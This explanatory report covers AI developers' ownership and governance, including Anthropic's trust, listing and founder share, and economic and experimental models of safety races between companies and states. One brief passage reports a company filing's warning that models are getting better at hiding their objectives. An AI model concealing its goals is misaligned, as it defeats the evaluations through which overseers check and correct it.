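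The trust's power is indirect. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot stop a release themselves and can only choose directors who might. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that shortly before the listing the trust's appointees did not even hold a majority on the board. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie.

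It is also unclear who would act if the trustees did their job badly. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders might well sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not those who allowed a profitable and unsafe strategy. The trust agreement was still unpublished when loops wrote in October 2026. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. After the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's registration statement.

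The listing also gave the founders a new kind of control, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including the board seats that the trust does not fill. Issuing more stock cannot dilute this control, which lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. According to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares generally cannot affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Most of the shares that Amazon and Google hold carry no vote.

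Public shareholders therefore cannot sack Anthropic's managers for being too careful. But the founders are also large shareholders, each with about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The value of the gift also depends on the share price.

In its registration statement, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also says that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives. Investors who read these warnings would find it hard to claim later that they weren't told safety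 might cost money.

In the prospectus, Anthropic promises much less about what it will give up. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow its capability research only if the whole industry does. In February 2026, it had already dropped its commitment to pause alone. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. That may be partly because a prospectus has to persuade people to buy shares, which makes it an imperfect guide to what managers will do.

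### Do staff and suppliers replace the shareholders?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In 2017 they argued that it can happen even when shareholders are not selfish, because shareholders in a single company face a collective-action problem. For example, a bidder might offer $120 a share for a careful company trading at $100 because he plans to cut its safety budget. A small shareholder might be willing to give up $30 a share to keep the company careful. But her decision almost never determines whether the bid succeeds, so she feels little responsibility for the outcome and takes the $20 profit. When the other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this cut the safety budget themselves before any bid arrives, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

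Hart and Zingales suggest writing a company's social goal into its charter, giving some shares extra votes, or putting a board like a charity's in charge. Anthropic has versions of all three, so a hostile bidder has little chance of taking it over. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences guard against the wrong people. AI companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on computing power from a few technology giants, and they pay both partly with a share of future profits. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They don't need votes to influence a company, because employees can leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and suppliers can withhold what it needs.

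Anthropic's listing strengthened some of these ties. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google paid about $10 billion for shares and still has a conditional agreement to provide up to $10 billion more in financing. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Both companies gain when Anthropic buys more computing power, whether or not its safety work keeps up.

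Employees who are hard to replace can also push a company towards safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He said that safety had taken a back seat to products at OpenAI. A company that depends on people like him has a commercial reason to keep them satisfied. Whether employees push for safety depends on whom the company hires and how much of their wealth is in its shares.

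Anthropic has also turned down business at real cost. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the test of a benefit corporation comes when the public benefit becomes costly. That happened when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A company that had come to pursue only profit would probably have given in, although a reputation for principle may also win customers. But the dispute was about how customers use a finished model, and refusing one customer does not give a rival the lead in the way that slowing research might.

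Foundations control many large European companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and their record is more encouraging than the theory of drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research that finds such companies fairly profitable and suggests that they resist short-term pressure better if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers. Anthropic's trust meets that condition better than OpenAI's foundation does. The same research suggests that foundation directors do best when they think of themselves as owners, which is hard for Anthropic's trustees because they serve one-year terms.

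Fried and his Harvard colleague Idan Reiter have nearly the opposite worry. In a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, they object to letting self-appointed people decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. They found only one earlier case of such "mission guardians", at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One case at an ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI, but a board that doesn't answer to shareholders can also make bad judgments about safety, and nobody can easily replace it.

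It is also hard to call these changes drift. Anthropic's founders have long argued that careful people should build the most capable models, because otherwise less careful people will. Somebody who believed this would raise billions, hire aggressively and release competitive products even if they didn't care about money. Anthropic's behaviour is therefore consistent with following its original plan as well as with having been captured by investors.

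### Are some kinds of owner safer?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that allows a rough comparison. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. The indicators covered six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded eight developers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

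| Developer | Ownership in December 2025 | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private benefit corporation with a trust | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Private benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Private, controlled by its founder | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Private, Chinese | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Listed, controlled by its founder | D | 1.10 |
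| DeepSeek | Private, Chinese, controlled by its founder | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, a listed Chinese company | D- | 0.98 |

The two benefit corporations scored highest, as the shareholder explanation predicts. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, was only 0.23 points behind OpenAI and almost one point ahead of Meta, which is also listed. Pressure from outside investors does not easily explain DeepSeek's D either, because a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder had paid for its research and it had almost no outside shareholders. No developer scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

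When shareholders can't constrain the people in charge of a company, those people can do what they want, which need not be safety work. Mark Zuckerberg's votes protect him from Meta's other shareholders at least as well as Anthropic's special share protects its founders, and Musk was equally secure at xAI. xAI was also a benefit corporation until it quietly dropped that status in 2024.

The index cannot isolate the effect of ownership because it covers only eight companies, which also differ in country, size and age. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to choose an unusual structure and to spend money on safety, so the structure may reflect their concern rather than cause the higher score. The index also grades a company's legal structure and mandate, which makes part of the link circular. Because the graders rely heavily on published documents, a developer that works carefully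 but discloses little will score badly. Chinese developers answer to different regulators and have less reason to publish the voluntary safety policies common in the United States.

A better test would be to follow one company through a change in ownership while its rivals stayed the same. OpenAI's conversion and Anthropic's listing come closest, but both happened while the technology, the competition and the law were changing quickly.

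### The need for money

OpenAI's history shows the effect of needing capital, separate from any duty to shareholders, more clearly than any comparison between companies does. In 2019 it had no shareholders and no legal duty to make a profit, but it sought investors because it could not otherwise afford to train larger models. SoftBank's condition six years later was a term of a contract and did not depend on any director's duty. OpenAI accepted it because it wanted the money.

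Anthropic's position is similar, although it is not short of cash. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, says that the AI giants need investment because revenue is not keeping pace with spending. Mowshowitz reports from the same filing that Anthropic generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. Both can be right, because the large bills are still to come. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. Zinner cites an estimate that the company kept about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private share sale, so it will need either much faster growth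 or more investors.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares without insisting on control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose, but they sold above the expected price range, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. The buyers knew that their votes would hardly count, and they were paying for growth. If Anthropic slowed down, they could not remove its managers, but they could sell their shares and decline to buy more. AI stocks fell in the week that the companies called for a slowdown, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for executives who sincerely want to. Critics of Anthropic quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*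 likewise think that fundraising and competition shape its decisions more than its formal governance does.

Changing who controls a company can therefore remove the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, but not the need for capital. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation of AI remains important however companies adapt their own governance. How much capital a developer needs depends on what it is trying to do. The cash Anthropic held before the offering would cover its safety computing, estimated earlier at $2.4 billion a year, for more than fifty years. It needs hundreds of billions more because it intends to keep building models as capable as its rivals'.

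## Why would AI companies that want to be careful still race one another?

Anthropic's founders justify keeping up with their rivals by arguing that less careful people would otherwise take the lead. Economists have studied this kind of argument for more than a decade. In their models, developers know about the danger and would prefer a slower pace, but competition makes them go fast anyway. The models differ on how strong this pressure is and whether more competitors make it worse.

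### A leader who cannot afford to be careful

Much of this work starts from a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everything the teams care about.

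The teams also care who wins, and Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this preference enmity, $e$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it thinks that outcome is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is then worth about $s-\Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The follower overtakes if $s-\Delta$ is larger, so the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

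$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an $e$ of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If $e$ rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If $e$ falls to 0.2, the danger disappears. Nobody in this example wants a disaster or answers to shareholders. The leader skimps on safety because a more careful leader would lose to a follower who was less careful still.

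In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another. Later work qualifies the last finding. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rivals will compete less if they discover they are far apart, but will cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly settles who wins.

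*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and points out that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, even one short of extinction, perhaps because the disaster would damage the economy it depends on. Companies still have an incentive to cut safety to improve their chances of winning, and each company that does so encourages the others to follow.

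### Racing for something worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

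When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

An invented example shows why a careful company might still race. Safe AGI is worth 20 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 50. Three companies are already racing, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A fourth would raise that chance to 32% and have a one-in-four chance of winning. If it stays out, it still expects to lose 15 from catastrophe. If it joins, it expects to lose 16 from catastrophe but gain 3.4 from the chance of winning safely, for a net loss of 12.6, so it joins. Yet even the company that reaches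 AGI first averages a loss of 2.4, and all four would have been better off if nobody had raced.

Making the catastrophe worse does little to deter the fourth company, because its joining adds only two percentage points to the risk. The catastrophe would have to cost more than 170 before staying out became the better choice. If joining added nothing to the risk, no cost would be high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this extreme case. In the model, the cost of catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff and cancels out when a competitor decides when to deploy, so its size does not slow the race. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their investment in lowering that risk.

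Whether a careful company races depends largely on whether it thinks its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. An executive who thinks AGI is coming anyway can sincerely warn about it while spending billions to build it. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A racing company's call for rules could therefore be both sincere and self-interested.

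Economists have not settled whether fewer companies would be safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more companies mean more danger, but one of them, Polborn, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the race less reckless. The two models represent danger differently, so a regulator deciding whether five companies should become three would need to know which model is closer to the truth before relying on either result.

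### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI developers. The model covers the period between an AI that automates AI engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Safety work always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

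A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each developer has a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize, $\Pi$, for commercial leadership. Developer $n$ wins the prize with probability

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

where $T_n$ is the month in which it finishes and $\kappa$ measures how much finishing early helps. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075. A developer that finishes a year before two level rivals then wins with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three finish together. The prize makes up half of the total value at stake, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

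Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's delay can lower the hazard because safety researchers learn more before the most dangerous models arrive. Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative hazard if all three developers wait one more month.

If only one developer takes the extra month, the hazard falls by a third of $V$. The delay costs that developer 0.25% of its expected value because the money arrives later. It also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it about 2.5% more. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of $V$ is at least 2.75%, or if $V$ is at least about 8.3%. The general condition is

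$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the total value. Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule delays all developers together, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the whole reduction in hazard counts in each developer's decision. The developers then accept another month of delay if $V$ is at least 0.25%. A racing developer needs 33 times as much added safety to accept the same delay.

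| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Finishing early does not help anyone win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

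The common rule is the developers' joint benchmark, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public and the benefits of AI to customers. Even a research share of 0.06% would be enough to finish, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it nearly 3,000 times in 69 months. If the industry's growth stalled sooner, the same rule would delay progress for much longer.

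In the model's main version, more developers mean a faster race. Two developers would use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and four would use 95%, the most the model allows. With one developer, the condition reduces to $V \geq r$, and the developer chooses the same pace as under the common rule. The only remaining shortfall would come from harm to the public.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own discounting of the future. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real open-source releases are delayed and leave some research private, which restores part of the race. They also help foreign rivals.

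### Is the prize the main cause?

Catastrophe risk is 75% when developers race, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if developers first start counting all the hazard from their own research, the risk falls to 33%, and changing the prize afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. On average across the two cases, changing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

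The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Racing developers weigh their private gains from speed, worth 2.75% a month, against only a third of the hazard, which has the same effect as tripling the gains. Taking away the prize reduces the gains being tripled, and making developers count the whole hazard removes the tripling. The effect of either change therefore depends on whether the other has already been made, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between the two causes.

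Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous world, in which full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Gap closed by removing the contest first | Gap closed by removing it second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At 25%, the danger that developers create for one another matters more on average than the prize. This unpriced harm is narrow because the only outsiders in the model are rival developers.

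The result also doesn't show that profit causes most of the danger. When Gan removes the contest, the developers still want to make money, but being fast no longer gains them a larger share of it. And the prize in the formula does not have to be money. Developers competing for fame or political power would behave the same way if they valued it as much.

### What one careful developer can achieve

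If one developer adopts the pace of the common rule by itself, its two rivals slow down a little, cutting research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that the same limit achieves when it binds everyone. Under a milder limit, one developer that cuts its research share to 10% by itself achieves 30% of the reduction that a common 10% limit would.

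The rivals slow down because each now has about a 50% chance of winning and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. A month's lead is then worth about 2.3% of each rival's expected value, slightly less than before. Their response depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that rivals respond to modest restraint by slowing down if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$ and by speeding up if it is smaller. In the main version both equal 3, so even the direction of the response is uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitment. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution.

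The careful developer also pays for its restraint. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Gan writes a developer's payoff as

$$U_n = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(B + \Pi p_n)$$

where $H$ is the industry's cumulative hazard. The first term is the probability that there is no catastrophe, the second accounts for delay, and the third is what the developer expects to own afterwards. If racing means a research share of 50% and holding back means 0.06%, this formula gives the payoffs below. A developer that survives but loses the race has a business worth 1.

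| What the two rivals do | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1.59 | 2.24 |
| One races | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Both race | 0.34 | 0.48 |

In every row, a developer gets more by racing than by holding back, yet all three would get more than three times as much from holding back together as from racing together. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would fail because each developer would gain by breaking it. Gan likewise expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised safety audits but no limit on speed.

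However, in the formula, the only loss from a catastrophe is the company. For people who think it would also kill them, holding back becomes the better choice in every row if they value that extra loss at more than about 2 on the same scale. So Gan's numbers do not explain why somebody who took a 75% risk of death seriously would race. Someone who races must think the risk is lower, care a great deal about winning, or think that restraint would hardly change the risk.

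One developer's restraint makes a large difference in this model because each developer accounts for a third of the hazard. It would usually matter less in a field of ten. The model also assumes that all developers are equally careful, so it leaves out the reason Anthropic's founders give for racing, which is that a more careful developer can make the world safer by winning.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

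The figures of 18 months and 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. More importantly, Gan does not measure how much a head start helps in the real AI market. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then finds the value of $\kappa$ that would make them choose 50%. Gan therefore attributes to the prize whatever discounting and shared hazard cannot explain.

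The results are sensitive to this choice. If a head start matters half as much, racing developers use 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they use 95%, and the risk is 81%. The ranking varies less than these figures do. When Gan changes the inputs one at a time and refits the model, removing the contest first still closes between 69% and 96% of the gap in the cases reported.

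If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lower, at 15%, removing the contest first closes only 35% of the gap. Below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if speed did nothing to help them win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for full-speed development should be higher than a general estimate. If executives privately believe the risk is about 10%, their speed is weak evidence that a race is forcing them to go faster than they want, because they may simply be less worried than Gan assumes.

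As in Gan's earlier model, a slowdown helps only if safety researchers use the time well. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow development. Better safety research would also lead racing developers to go faster. If the research were 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but the faster pace would bring it back up to 66%.

In this model, developers earn nothing from customers during the race and choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to each other's moves as real rivals can. The 65% average is therefore best read as an example of how a prize and a shared danger reinforce each other, not as an estimate of how much of today's risk comes from competition.

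### How people behave in a small race

Economic models assume that competitors calculate their best responses. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

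The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If two players tied, they split the prize and both faced the risk.

In the 90% group this produces a dilemma. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins but runs a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. If both are always unsafe, they expect about 7 points each. Each player gains from a little recklessness as long as the other stays safe, so each has a reason to take slightly more risk than the other.

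Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no safer than those facing 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that a higher maximum risk would make people safer. After the first round, players made unsafe choices 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. The experimenters later added a 10% group, where the figure was 64.0%. Willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict unsafe choices either.

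They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In fuller analyses, the odds were nearly twice as high for an average player who had just played safe. But the effect was weaker in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for players who had just played safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

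The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, when both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a similar analysis that left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

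The experiment also could not measure the effect of competition itself, because every player had a rival. A player's recklessness risked a setback only to their own earnings, not to their rival's. The players were also playing for £2, without pressure from investors or a board. The results are consistent with recklessness spreading between rivals, but they do not show how strongly it spreads among AI companies.

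### When a company would rather let its rival go first

Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that each have a finished AI product and don't know whether it is safe. Each can release its product now or test it privately for one period first. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The two products may share flaws because developers use similar methods. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after the other company enters.

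Suppose the products are identical, there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe, and private tests always reveal the truth. A safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 1 in liability. Releasing now therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period, and the companies would earn most together if both tested first. But the first to release also has a 45% chance of a lasting advantage. What happens depends on how much of the market it would keep:

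- **At 80%,** the advantage is worth 0.135, so each company releases at once whatever the other does.
- **At 70%,** it is worth 0.09. Neither company wants to release alone, but if one does, the other wants to follow, because they would share the first-period loss. Both waiting and both releasing are equilibria.
- **At 60%,** it is worth 0.045, and both companies wait.

The companies and their products are the same in both cases, but the first is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in the stag hunt a race driven by fear of missing out. They think first movers in AI could gain from users' data, from customers who find it hard to switch, and from using their own models to build better ones. They also cite research suggesting that users' data may help less in some markets.

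If private tests are poor, a company may prefer to wait and see what happens when its rival releases first. Suppose the products have a 62% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 72% of unsafe products, and the first company to release would keep 60% of the market. The company that goes first expects to lose 0.01, while the one that watches expects to gain 0.15. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects to gain 0.04. The companies would make more money in total if one went first, but neither wants to because it would expect a loss.

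Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, companies tend to race when the chance of an unsafe product is low and to wait for each other when it is higher. If the chance is high enough, both would wait even if they could coordinate. So competition speeds up releases most when companies think their products are not too likely to be unsafe.

This mechanism is more relevant to releasing products than to developing more powerful ones. Watching a rival's release helps if the rival can stop the worst possible accident by withdrawing the product, but not if the accident destroys both companies. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product would do great harm, it is usually best for society if both companies delay, even if an early release would earn them more.

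## Would governments race even if no company sought a profit?

Suppose government laboratories replaced every frontier developer and the United States and China remained rivals. If the laboratories still cut safety work to save time, state rivalry would be enough to cause underinvestment.

### What states have done without shareholders

The Soviet biological weapons programme had a fatal safety failure even though it had no owners seeking a profit. On April 2, 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores over the city while drying them for weapons. According to Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the programme, workers had taken out a clogged exhaust filter and left a note about it. The supervisor did not copy the note into the official log, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. More than 60 people died, and for over a decade the government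 blamed contaminated meat.

The accident shows that a state can be careless without a profit motive, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry makes states careless, because any factory can forget a filter. A private drug company that did so would have faced inspectors, lawsuits and newspapers, but secrecy protected the Sverdlovsk plant from all three. Rivalry better explains why the plant existed. A state can race against a rival that has already stopped, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s. The United States had given up such weapons in 1969, but Alibek recalled assuming that the Americans were lying.

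The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak is a clearer case of sacrificing safety for speed. Its managers were hurrying to match the American atomic bomb, and from 1949 they dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from.

The American bomb programme took at least one danger more seriously. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, so they calculated the chance before the first test and found it was small. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. The villagers on the Techa had no say over Mayak, whereas a burning atmosphere would have killed the physicists too. But the check required only some calculations, so it doesn't show whether the programme would have accepted a year's delay in the middle of a war.

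### The claim that rivalry forces a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a race between states in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to give its first owner such a large military advantage that a country a few months behind might never catch up. On this view, a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see why it needed to have it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a passage in which he calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because either side could break out of it and each would fear that the other was about to.

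Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win by a comfortable margin and use part of its lead to work on safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some theoretical support, since a leader in it chooses more safety as its lead grows. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies several gaps in the plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

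### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the argument as a game between two identical countries. All three work at RAND, a research institute that advises governments. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of the countries will develop AGI.

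The country that gets the technology first receives $A$, and the other receives $B$ because it can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents the added risk of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first from 0.5 to $1-x$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from this is larger than the cost:

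$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 0.3, so the gain is 12. The table below gives invented payoffs for a small cost and a large one.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if $c$ is 5 | Payoff if $c$ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 65 | 50 |

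With a cost of 5, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, but with a cost of 20 it does best to match its rival, which makes the game a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). The title of their report therefore describes only one of its two results. They do not estimate any of the quantities, so the model does not show which game the United States and China are in.

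At both costs, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second country's acceleration raised $c$ by more than 12, each country would prefer to stay at the baseline even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations.

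Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. In each round there is a probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. A country gets $C$ per round if both keep to the baseline and $F$ if it accelerates alone. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium when

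$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\right] < C - F$$

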